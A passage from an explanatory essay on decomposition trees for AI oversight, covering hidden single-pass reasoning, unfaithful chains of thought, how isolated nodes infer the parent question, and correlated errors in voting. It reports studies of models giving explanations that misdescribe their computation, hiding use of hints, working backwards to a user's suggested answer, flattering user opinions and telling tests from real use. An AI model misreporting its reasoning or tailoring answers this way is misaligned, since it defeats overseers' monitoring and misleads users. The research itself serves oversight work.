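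These last figures matter for trees because the theorems apply only to long enough inputs. A leaf usually gets a short question, and a large model has dozens of layers, so a good deal of reasoning might fit into one pass before the theorems' limits apply. But a model may not have learned to use that capacity. He and colleagues also gave the rotations to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and no special training for the task. Without a chain, none scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. With its full chain, the largest got 62% right on four rotations and 29% on eight.

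On mathematics benchmarks, where the ceiling is unknown, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did. This is probably because the model only has to find the sentence that gives the answer, and it can do that whatever order the sentences are in. In an experiment with Qwen3-32B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy was 33% when half of the chain was kept, and 38% of these half-chains already contained the answer.

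On hard problems, an inspector who reads the chain of thought is reading steps the model needed to reach its answer. But the theorems don't require the chain to be truthful, or even written in a language people understand.

### What fits into a single pass

Minutes of human work are a more familiar measure of what a leaf can do than the Gemma bounds or the ceilings. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used this measure in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. He gave models easy math problems to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, and had a language model estimate how long each problem would take a person. A model's time horizon is the length of problem, in human time, that it gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's was an estimated 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every nine months.

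Two more doublings would bring it to 14 minutes by mid-2027. The human worker in Ought's thought experiment had about that long for a whole task, including notes and calculations, while the model would work without writing anything down. This extrapolation is based on one set of easy problems with estimated human times, and it doesn't cover other kinds of work. Small nodes were supposed to keep each step simple enough to check, but a one-word answer can already replace several minutes of human arithmetic.

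In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt also tested how well models answer multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. One example asks which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can identify element 86, radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step questions. GPT-4, an older model, got 10% and 4%. With four steps, every model was at or near chance.

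Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because the service he used to reach the model may sometimes have omitted the reasoning from its responses. On questions that required recalling two separate facts and adding them, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. When the sum then had to be converted into the name of an element, their accuracy fell to 36% and 7%. The models can look up several facts side by side in one pass, but they have trouble when one lookup depends on another.

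*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found much the same when comparing model designs on questions about years of birth. Every model scored above 99% when the question named the person, but most did little better than guessing when they first had to work out who the person was. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text came first. Models seem to face similar limits when planning several moves ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that models can discover multi-step plans within one pass when trained only on whether they reached the goal. They managed more steps than earlier work had suggested, but far fewer than the 15 or more that small models can learn from a graded series of exercises.

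None of this limits how much a model can know. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three older open models with and without a written chain of reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the largest model scored 40% without the chain and 94% with it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it went from 82% to 84%. Across all three models, the chain added 54 to 68 points in mathematics and at most 5 on the two tests of knowledge. The models may have seen some of the knowledge questions in training, which would make those questions look easier than they are, but a leaf also relies on recall from training when it answers a question about The Shins.

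A bound on depth gives an inspector only limited reassurance. It can rule out a sufficiently long hidden calculation in a leaf, but most model intuition probably draws on broad knowledge and needs few sequential steps. Suppose the model has to judge at a leaf which of two contractors seems more reliable. It can draw on everything it has learned about companies, prices and the wording of offers in one pass, and return a name. If it has picked up a prejudice against small firms, applying that prejudice takes very little depth.

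One pass can either use an intermediate fact or skip it, even when people would consider that fact necessary. When Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state where Dallas is, the model first represented Texas internally and then got from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), however, describes an effect it calls intuition-like, in which models recall the fact at the end of such a chain directly. A leaf that returns "Austin" could have used either process.

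An inspector also can't assume that a node did little because it wrote nothing of substance. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested how models perform when they get filler tokens, which carry no content, before they answer. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 62% to 92% on arithmetic problems, though the way it had to be tested may have skewed the results. GPT-5.2 barely changed on arithmetic and did slightly worse on multiplication. He et al. point out that filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel but not more steps in sequence, since the model doesn't choose the tokens and can't pass results through them. None of this extra calculation shows in the text.

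### Written reasons and the actual process

A node's explanation of its answer may describe a process that never took place. Anthropic's clearest example is Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adding 36 and 59, which it does along two paths at once. One path roughly estimates the sum, somewhere in the low nineties, while the other works out only the last digit, getting 5 from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95.

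When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it wrote that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums on its own and came up with a different method.

The mismatch doesn't affect this sum, but it could mislead someone who checks the explanation, finds a sound method, and concludes that the next sum will be right too. If the model's rough estimate is off by ten, the model will answer 85 or 105, and the explanation may still include carrying the 1.

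In this case the explanation came after the answer and so couldn't have affected it, whereas a chain of thought comes first and may affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question influences the chain and the chain determines the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful when something in the question affects the answer directly, bypassing the chain, which may still look plausible. To tell which has happened, one can change the chain and see whether the answer changes.

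Anthropic found that one model's written reasoning matched its internal computation in some cases but not others. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it mentioned the square root of 64 in its chain of thought and did compute that internally. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator and the researchers saw no trace of any calculation. When a user suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

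Few people can look inside a model, so most researchers use hints to test for faithfulness. In a careful version described in *CRoS* (2026), researchers take questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to it. Because the model had the right answer before, the hint almost certainly caused the switch. The score is the share of these cases in which the chain mentions that the hint played a part. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

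Newer models still do this, but not in every situation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It measured concealed use of hints as

Δ = share of items where the model follows the hint without saying so − share where it picks the same answer with no hint

All eleven models followed simple hints, which give the answer away directly, more often than chance would explain, and often didn't mention it. For hints that a model must first work out, Δ fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these complicated hints but almost always said so. A possible explanation, based on the ceiling theorems, is that when using a hint takes several steps, the model has to do them in its chain of thought, where people can read them.

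This is awkward for decomposition trees, because splitting a question is meant to make each piece easy, and a model can answer an easy piece without its chain of thought. The smaller the node, the less reason there is to think that its written reasoning influenced its answer. Splitting can still make the reasoning of the whole tree more faithful, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues found, but that gain comes from limiting what each node is shown, not from the explanations it writes.

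A chain of reasoning may read well without having determined the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" chains, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The written steps were 96% as similar to each other as in cases where the answers agreed, and the change was mostly in the closing explanation of what the answer was based on. If the same steps fit either answer, they can't have determined which one the model gave. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

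This also may not improve with newer models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Pressure on the written reasoning during training can have this effect, but the finding alone doesn't show that it was the cause.

### When only the result comes back

A model can do far more as an agent than in a single pass, because it can write down as much as it likes and read it again. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on Greenblatt's mathematics problems when it answered at once. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that as an agent it completed half of the tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The uncertainty range for that estimate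 runs from under two hours to over twenty. METR's tasks also differ from Greenblatt's problems, so one can't simply divide the two figures to measure the gain.

If all of this work passes through readable text, the agent's opaque serial depth is no greater than that of the model inside it. But the node above sees only the result, so all the work behind it is opaque to that node. Suppose Gemma 3 27B writes 100,000 tokens of working and passes on only the last line. For the node above, the upper bound on serial depth from the question to that line is 100,000 times 11,662, or more than a billion steps. The calculation is the same when nobody can read the model's chain of thought, as happens when an agent deletes its notes.

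He and colleagues explain why the node above can't always make up for this by checking the result. Suppose an agent returns only the final orientation after a long list of rotations, and a model node has to determine in one pass whether it is correct. If the node could do this reliably, one could solve the task with a shallow computation by running the check on all 60 orientations in parallel and taking the one it accepts. The ceiling rules that out, so the node would have to do the long calculation itself to check the answer.

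The argument applies only when there are few enough possible answers to try them all. It doesn't apply to finding two prime numbers whose product is a given large number, because there are far too many candidates, although anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. Many of the questions people would give to a tree have answers that are harder to check. For example, a recommendation between three transit system designs has only three possible answers, but there is no quick test for any of them.

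The agent could also return the orientation after every rotation, so that the node above can check each one against the one before, all in a single pass. This only works if no step hides a long calculation. A summary would be shorter, but if the agent writes it after the work, it may be no more accurate than the account of carrying the 1. The reader would need the log to check it.

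## What a node can infer about the question it is not shown

A node's explanation may leave out whatever swayed its answer, so it would be safer to keep such influences out of the node's input. Suppose a user asks a tree whether their city should replace its buses with trams, and adds that they are strongly in favour. A model given the whole message may estimate the cost a little low and never mention why. Under context isolation, the node that estimates the cost is given only "What does a kilometre of tram line cost to build?" It can't adjust the figure to please the user, because its input doesn't include the user's preference.

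The protection fails if the subquestion passes the user's preference on, or if the node can guess the preference from the little it sees.

### Splitting with and without isolation

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how much isolation helps. They used a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, trained further to be helpful, and tested it on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require several steps of reasoning, OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

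The model answered every question in three ways. With an ordinary chain of thought, it reasoned step by step and then chose an option. With decomposition in one context, it wrote and answered one subquestion at a time, and the main question stayed in the context throughout. With decomposition in isolated contexts, it answered each subquestion in a fresh prompt, as in the tree about The Shins.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Decomposition in isolated contexts |
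|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The researchers planted a mistake by having the same model rewrite one step of the reasoning to be wrong. The model then continued from that step and answered the question. If the answer changed, it must have depended on the reasoning to some degree. For the last row, the user's message named a wrong option as probably correct and asked for the model's opinion. The model never mentioned this suggestion in the reasoning that the researchers read, so a reader would have missed the influence shown by the lost accuracy.

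Most of the rise in the second row came from splitting the question, and isolation added only five points. Splitting in one context made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion, and only isolation helped. Even when the model answered directly after seeing some example questions with their answers, the suggestion lowered its score by 16.6 points. In another test, the researchers cut the reasoning off early to see how much of it the model needed for its final answer. Here too, splitting in one context did about as well as a chain of thought, while the isolated version relied on its reasoning considerably more.

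The evidence on bias is weaker than it appears in the table. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested a second bias by making "A" the correct option in every example they gave the model. All three methods were about equally resistant to it, so the case for isolation depends mainly on the test with the user's suggestion. Questions in two of the datasets had only two options, which probably distorted the size of the effect.

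The isolated tree was also less accurate than a chain of thought. The model was right 79.7% of the time when it answered directly after the examples. A chain of thought raised that by 6.3 points, and the isolated tree raised it by only a third as much. On the elementary science questions, the isolated tree did worse than direct answering, scoring 85.7% against 88.0%.

### How a bias gets past isolation

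Isolation hides the main question from the leaves, but one node must still split that question and another must answer it. The splitting node receives the user's suggestion and can write subquestions mostly about the suggested option. The recomposing node receives the main question again, with all the subanswers, and can disregard the ones that don't fit. The remaining loss of 9.2 points presumably came from these two nodes, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Sometimes the subanswers supported more than one option and the model picked one without discussing the others, so even a weak suggestion could decide the answer.

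One could delete the user's suggestion before recomposition. This would be easy in the experiment, where the suggestion is a separate sentence, but many questions contain an opinion that can't be removed. For example, "Why did the city's tram project fail?" assumes that the project failed, so a recomposing node that receives the question also receives the conclusion the user expects.

Another test shows that isolation can seem to work for the wrong reason. Users said they held a view on philosophy, politics or language technology, then asked a related question. A model that ignored the user's view would disagree with it about half the time. The isolated tree disagreed in 14.7% of its answers, compared with 4.7% for a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as a success, because the model was openly trying to work out what the user would like to hear. It probably failed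 because its subquestions were too badly worded to convey the user's views to the isolated nodes. If so, a model that writes better subquestions would agree with users more often.

The measures also give little information about where the subanswers came from or whether they're right. If the model changes its final answer after someone alters "1996", we learn only that the answer depended on that year. A tree could get every subanswer wrong and still do very well on this test. The ideal score is also below 100%, because many introduced mistakes shouldn't change the final answer. If someone changes 1996 to 1998, The Shins still come before Paramore, and a faithful model will still answer "Yes".

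Claude 1.3 is long out of date, and the closest newer evidence is about splitting a question without isolating the parts. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the sentiment of 100 short texts. When prompted to break down the signs of sentiment one by one, the model relied more on the individual steps (20.6% instead of 11.9% on the paper's measure), but its accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Asking it to explain why each step was necessary produced more steps but barely increased its reliance on them. The experiment doesn't show whether isolation would protect a current model from a user's suggestion as well as it protected Claude 1.3.

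### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

How much a subquestion reveals about its parent question also matters for Christiano's plan to protect workers from harmful arguments by giving them only small pieces. The plan depends on every split producing simpler questions, and Christiano's proposed definition of "simpler" leads to a condition on how easily one can guess the parent.

Imagine asking a person to make up a question at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability that they come up with Q. The complexity of Q, in bits, is

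k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

A question that the person would produce one time in a thousand has a complexity of about 10 bits.

Half the time, the person uses a particular method. They make up a question, imagine splitting it into N subquestions, and choose one of those at random. Now take a subquestion q that could have come from any of several parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The person gets to q through the parent Q₁ with probability ½ × µ(Q₁) × 1/N, and likewise for the other parents. Since they might also come up with q in some other way,

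µ(q) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The subquestion q is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(q) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this whenever

µ(Q) / (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) < 1/(2N)

The left side is the probability that Q is the parent, as judged by someone who sees only q and knows how common each possible parent is. So a subquestion is simpler than its parent if the probability of guessing that parent from it is less than 1/(2N). With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, or about 3%. Since 32 is 2⁵, the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

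The subquestion "When did the First World War end?" should pass. Suppose it comes up in answering 200 different questions, all equally common. The best guess at the parent question is then right one time in 200, well below the limit. The subquestion discards 7.6 bits, and by the inequality it is at least 2.6 bits simpler than any of its parents.

A node that receives the subquestion "Did the fall in wheat prices after the First World War ruin enough Kansas banks to help cause the Great Depression?" can infer that somebody is looking for the causes of the Great Depression. If only two equally common questions would ever lead to this subquestion, a guess at the parent question is right half the time, so the subquestion discards only 1 bit and fails the condition. It might still be simpler than its parent, since people could come up with it in other ways, but the inequality no longer guarantees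 this and even allows it to be 4 bits more complex.

The limit gets stricter as the number of subquestions grows. The tree about The Shins has two subquestions, so its limit is 1/4. "When was the band The Shins formed?" is surely within that limit, because few people would guess that the other band is Paramore. A node shown both subquestions would immediately guess the parent question, which is a good reason to hide the other subquestions too.

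Christiano was certain that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected that people could find a better one. It also doesn't quite fit the problem of bias, because it concerns the exact parent question. Two hundred different questions might lead to "By how much do tram projects usually exceed their budgets?", and most might come from people who suspect that trams are a waste of money. The subquestion would pass, even though the node could still infer which answer those people would welcome.

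Wording also creates a difficulty, because the probability µ applies to a question exactly as phrased, and an unusual phrase or unnecessary detail rules out many possible parents. Someone checking whether a subquestion is general enough will probably look at its meaning and overlook such details.

### Guessing from small cues

If a subquestion really has 200 equally likely parents, no model can guess the right one more than once in 200 tries on average. Pretrained models make that condition harder to meet because they pick up cues that a person would miss, so a subquestion may leave out far less information about its parent than its author believes.

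Five bits is a small amount to recover. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a text, without giving them web access, a list of names or other samples of the person's writing. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews, never made public, by 3,342 reviewers for a 2020 machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of these reviews. Identifying one of 3,342 equally likely reviewers takes almost 12 bits.

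A subquestion gives a model much less evidence of who the user is than a review gives of who the reviewer is. It is usually a single sentence, and short texts are much harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 43% of stories with more than 4,000 words, but only 14% of those with fewer than 500. A model also usually writes the subquestion, which removes most of the user's style. When a detector had flagged a published review as AI-written, the models could name the reviewer only 1% to 4% of the time. The model also has to know the person's writing already. Fable 5.2 almost never correctly named Reddit users it rated as completely unfamiliar.

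However, the topic of a question survives when a model rewrites it, and a node can infer more about the parent from the topic than from the style. Desai and colleagues tested how well a model can identify a paper's authors from its topic alone, using 34 recent papers on language technology. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. At least one of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases, and in 53% with the title and abstract. When the model read the full text and had to name an author, it was right 76% of the time.

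Five keywords are roughly comparable to a short subquestion, and 12% is well above the limit of 3% for a split into 16. The comparison is loose, because the model had two guesses, any co-author counted, and it was looking for a person rather than a question. The 12% is also an average, probably over a few papers whose keywords identified the authors and many whose keywords were almost no help. The subquestions in a tree are likely to vary in the same way.

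A node may also have more information than its subquestion. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. A tree that handles only one kind of request similarly narrows the possibilities for its nodes. If a bank uses a tree to assess loan applications, and the prompt at each node mentions the bank, then a question about the average income of hairdressers has a fairly obvious parent. A node that can search the web has access to still more information. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used web search and lists of candidates to match pseudonymous users across platforms. Longer reasoning also helps. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had only a little knowledge of, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 44% at the highest.

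Answer options can also reveal a question. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the options of a multiple-choice question sometimes reconstructed the question, such as one about what happens to a wooden log when it burns. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, also accepts an inexact guess if someone who knows the answer to the guessed question could probably answer the original. This standard is more useful for assessing bias than Christiano's, which requires the exact parent question.

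Several subquestions together reveal far more than each does separately. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) had research agents answer questions that required both a company's private documents and the web, while another model saw only the web searches. In their example, an agent searches twice for the growth in online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Each search looks harmless alone, but together they suggest that the shop's traffic grew by 15%, because the last search contains the answer to an earlier question. Decomposition trees reveal earlier answers in the same way whenever they insert one subanswer into the next subquestion.

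An observer may be able to infer a user's request without seeing the agent's searches. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) reconstructed users' requests from little more than a list of the websites an agent visited, about 70 per request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for having the same purpose as the original request, but only 0.52 for meaning the same thing. The test had just 20 requests.

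A tree probably can't avoid revealing the main question through its subquestions, because good subquestions must together contain most of it. An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this for training in *Cycle-Consistent Search*. They reward a search agent when another model can reconstruct the original question from the agent's searches and their results. Agents trained this way did about as well as those trained on the correct answers. The researchers had to mask names in the searches, which otherwise repeated so much of the question's wording that reconstruction was too easy. Christiano's condition applies to each subquestion separately, so it allows the full set to reveal the parent. But a tree that relies on this must ensure that no leaf sees several subquestions.

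Models can learn to write less revealing questions. Gurung and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for searches that revealed a company's private facts. The share of runs with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for accuracy alone made leaks more common, and telling models to protect privacy had mixed effects. A similar penalty might teach a splitting node to reveal less of the main question.

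### What a guess does to the answer

A model that can guess its context doesn't necessarily do so unprompted. In these experiments, researchers asked the model to guess, whereas a leaf estimating the cost of a tram line may never guess who wants the estimate.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) draws this distinction for another kind of hidden context, whether a conversation is a test or real use. The researchers showed 12 models whole transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. The probability that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation was between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. These results measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted.

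A wrong guess can distort an answer just as much as a right one. The models in that study mistook real conversations with GPT and Gemini models for tests more often than real conversations with Claude, mostly because of how the models wrote. Staab and colleagues (2024), whose work *SPARC* (2026) summarises, found that pretrained models can infer personal attributes of Reddit users without having memorised their posts. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents six frontier models misjudging an author's age, with confidence that didn't match their accuracy. It also cites Wyss and Overdorf (2025), who found that when the true author isn't among the candidates, a model tends to pick someone from the same demographic group. A leaf that wrongly takes a question about tram budgets to be an opponent's could slant its answer to please that opponent.

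Asking the node what it has guessed is an unreliable check. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. She found that the reasons models gave for naming her were often "absolute nonsense". For example, Claude wrote that effective altruists famously love a film she had reviewed, but she doubts that they do. Desai and colleagues had a model check factual claims in such explanations and found that 96% held up, but a claim can be true without being the reason the model chose a name.

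The 2023 experiment couldn't have detected bias that comes from a leaf guessing the user's opinion, because the user's wrong suggestion was arbitrary and no leaf could have inferred it from the topic. Real opinions are more predictable, and a leaf might guess many of them from the subject of the question and a loaded word or two. The loss of 9.2 points may therefore understate how much bias affects the answers when users express opinions they actually hold.

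An isolated node's answer depends on the main question only through the words of the subquestion, which limits what the node can guess. Suppose one user favours trams and another opposes them, but both of their trees contain the subquestion "What does a kilometre of tram line cost to build?" The node receives identical input in both cases, so its answers will on average be the same for both users, whatever it guesses. To test whether a user's opinion affects the subquestions, one can attach opposite opinions to the same main question and compare the resulting trees. If the subquestion in the opponent's tree specifies "including overruns" and the one in the supporter's tree doesn't, the opinion has changed the wording that the node sees.

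This test can't detect a bias that affects every user equally. If the node assumes that anyone who asks about the cost of trams opposes them, its estimate may be too high for everybody. Some biases don't depend on the node guessing why it is being asked. A model prejudiced against small firms will rate one as less reliable whether or not it can infer that a contract depends on the answer.

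## How errors combine when one model fills every node

The model's own biases and gaps in knowledge are present at every node it fills. How much harm they do depends on how the tree combines the answers. This harm is easiest to calculate when the final answer depends on every leaf being right.

### A hundred leaves

Suppose such a tree has 100 leaves, and each is right 99% of the time. If the leaves fail independently of each other, the probability that none of them fails is

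0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose a tree has 100 leaves, each leaf independently fails 1% of the time, and any failure makes the final answer wrong. The tree then fails almost two times in three, though checking a few leaves would probably reveal no errors. Combining the answers two at a time requires another 99 nodes, and if those also fail 1% of the time, the whole tree succeeds only 14% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to put each leaf's question to three copies of the model and take the majority answer. Let e be the probability that one copy is wrong. The majority is wrong if two copies are wrong and one is right, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are wrong:

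3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

With e = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 0.03%. Leaving recomposition aside again, the tree now succeeds with probability (1 − 0.000298)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also used votes at every step to complete its million-step task.

Now suppose the copies share half of their error. On 0.5% of questions all three give the same wrong answer, and on the rest each copy is wrong about 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. A single copy is still wrong about 1% of the time, so a test of one copy would show no difference. But the majority is now wrong with probability

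0.005 + 0.995 × (3 × 0.005² − 2 × 0.005³) ≈ 0.0051

and the tree succeeds with probability 0.9949¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60. Almost all of the remaining error is the shared half, which no number of votes can remove. Even with a thousand copies at each leaf, the tree would succeed only 61% of the time.

These figures still depend on different leaves failing independently. If the model instead got either all 100 leaves right or all 100 wrong, the tree would succeed 99% of the time without any voting. Correlated errors across leaves therefore make flawless runs more common but failures much worse. In many trees, unlike this one, a wrong subanswer doesn't always change the result.

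### Christiano's reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano was concerned that errors would compound in iterated amplification, because each round builds a stronger worker out of many calls to a weaker one. If ten calls each fail 1% of the time and one failure spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. After a few more rounds, it would nearly always fail. He used the term "reliability amplification" for turning a worker that usually behaves well into one that fails far less often.

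In his proposal, each worker is drawn at random and is an adversary with probability ε and well-meaning otherwise. Three workers talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals.

If ε is small, the probability of two or more adversaries is only about 3ε², so the main risk is a single adversary, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would choose the adversary's one time in three, and the failure rate would be 3ε × 1/3 = ε, the same as with one worker. The scheme therefore depends on the two well-meaning workers recognising each other, or a good proposal, better than chance. If the group chose the adversary's proposal only one time in six, the failure rate would halve. Ten rounds with the same advantage would reduce it to about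 a thousandth of ε, but would require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 workers.

A plain majority vote counts identical answers, so the copies don't need to discuss them. That works for the founding year of a band but not for "Draft a transit plan", which has many good answers. Christiano imagined a worker that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and if the copies with good answers can't agree on one, the failure rate stays at 1%.

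A series of decisions is harder still, because each worker may have its own plan, and choosing one worker's first step commits the group to that worker's plan. If that worker later fails, the other two can't carry on, so the group needs a joint plan that any of them could continue. The workers also need to be about equally able, since two well-meaning humans probably couldn't outvote a hostile superintelligence that can talk to them first.

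The talking needed for each vote takes time away from the task, so the group loses some ability every time it votes. Suppose one round of splitting makes failures ten times as common, and one round of voting makes them a hundred times rarer. One vote then cancels the increase in failures from two rounds of splitting, and the scheme makes progress if those two rounds add more ability than the vote takes away. Christiano thought something like this was quite plausible but not certain.

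Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tried a simpler version with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. After the model solved a mathematics problem, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model's next answer was wrong in 62 of 100 attempts. When six copies judged each answer and at least four had to approve it, only 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. A single copy approved good answers 73% of the time and bad ones 21% of the time, which is the kind of advantage Christiano hoped for.

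In another test, a chatbot had to keep a password secret. A simple estimate, which treated all bad responses as equally likely to win approval, predicted that 2.2% of accepted responses would be unsafe, but the true figure was 3.2%. The estimate was too low because some bad responses are more convincing than others and so win approval more often. Watts and Sokol can guarantee an arbitrarily low failure rate only if some good response wins more approval than every bad one.

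### Ten copies of one mind

In Christiano's calculation, failure depends on which worker one draws, and a well-meaning worker means well on every input. He treated workers that fail on particular inputs as a separate problem, security amplification. One reader asked whether the proposal relied on independent results, since three identical agents would add nothing to each other.

Copies of a language model have the same parameters and differ only because a model usually picks each token with some randomness. If training left the model with the wrong year for The Shins, every copy has that error, and an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead them all.

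Two copies of a model make independent random choices on a given question, but the probability of error varies from question to question. Voting can therefore have different effects on two models that are each wrong 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of error on every question, so a majority vote of three copies lowers its error to 0.03%. The second is wrong 80% of the time on one question in 80 and never wrong on the rest. On the hard questions, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.90, so voting raises the model's overall error slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

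*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" to mean that voting over a model's sampled answers lowers accuracy. It measured this effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting backfired on 57% and 66% of the questions for the two small models tested, according to Althoubi's summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). More votes make the effect worse because they make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, even when that answer is wrong.

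Agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between how often a model's samples agreed and whether the majority was correct. It was positive in all twelve combinations tested but never above 0.6. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA-Diamond question, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. That figure is a little uncertain because students on a course made the runs and didn't record the exact model version.

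Repeated runs of one model also share errors outside science. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while an ordinary single call scored 78.5. Two or more of the runs would make the same mistake, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots, and the vote would select the wrong answer.

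Althoubi asked whether reasoning before answering spreads a model's errors out or concentrates them. The open Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same parameters, so nothing else about the model changes. Each model answered every problem eight times. The measure is the probability that two of its wrong answers to a problem are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a, and the sum runs over each distinct wrong answer. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four are identical and the other two differ from those four and from each other, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. The table gives the average for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters.

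| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The smaller model showed the same pattern on all five benchmarks, although the jump on AMC is based on few problems. On MMLU-Pro, two random choices among the nine wrong options would match only 11% of the time.

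Voting didn't become less useful overall, because reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. In mathematics, eight votes removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. So a leaf that reasons will probably be right more often, but when it's wrong, sampling it again is more likely to give the same wrong answer.

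### Do different models make different mistakes?

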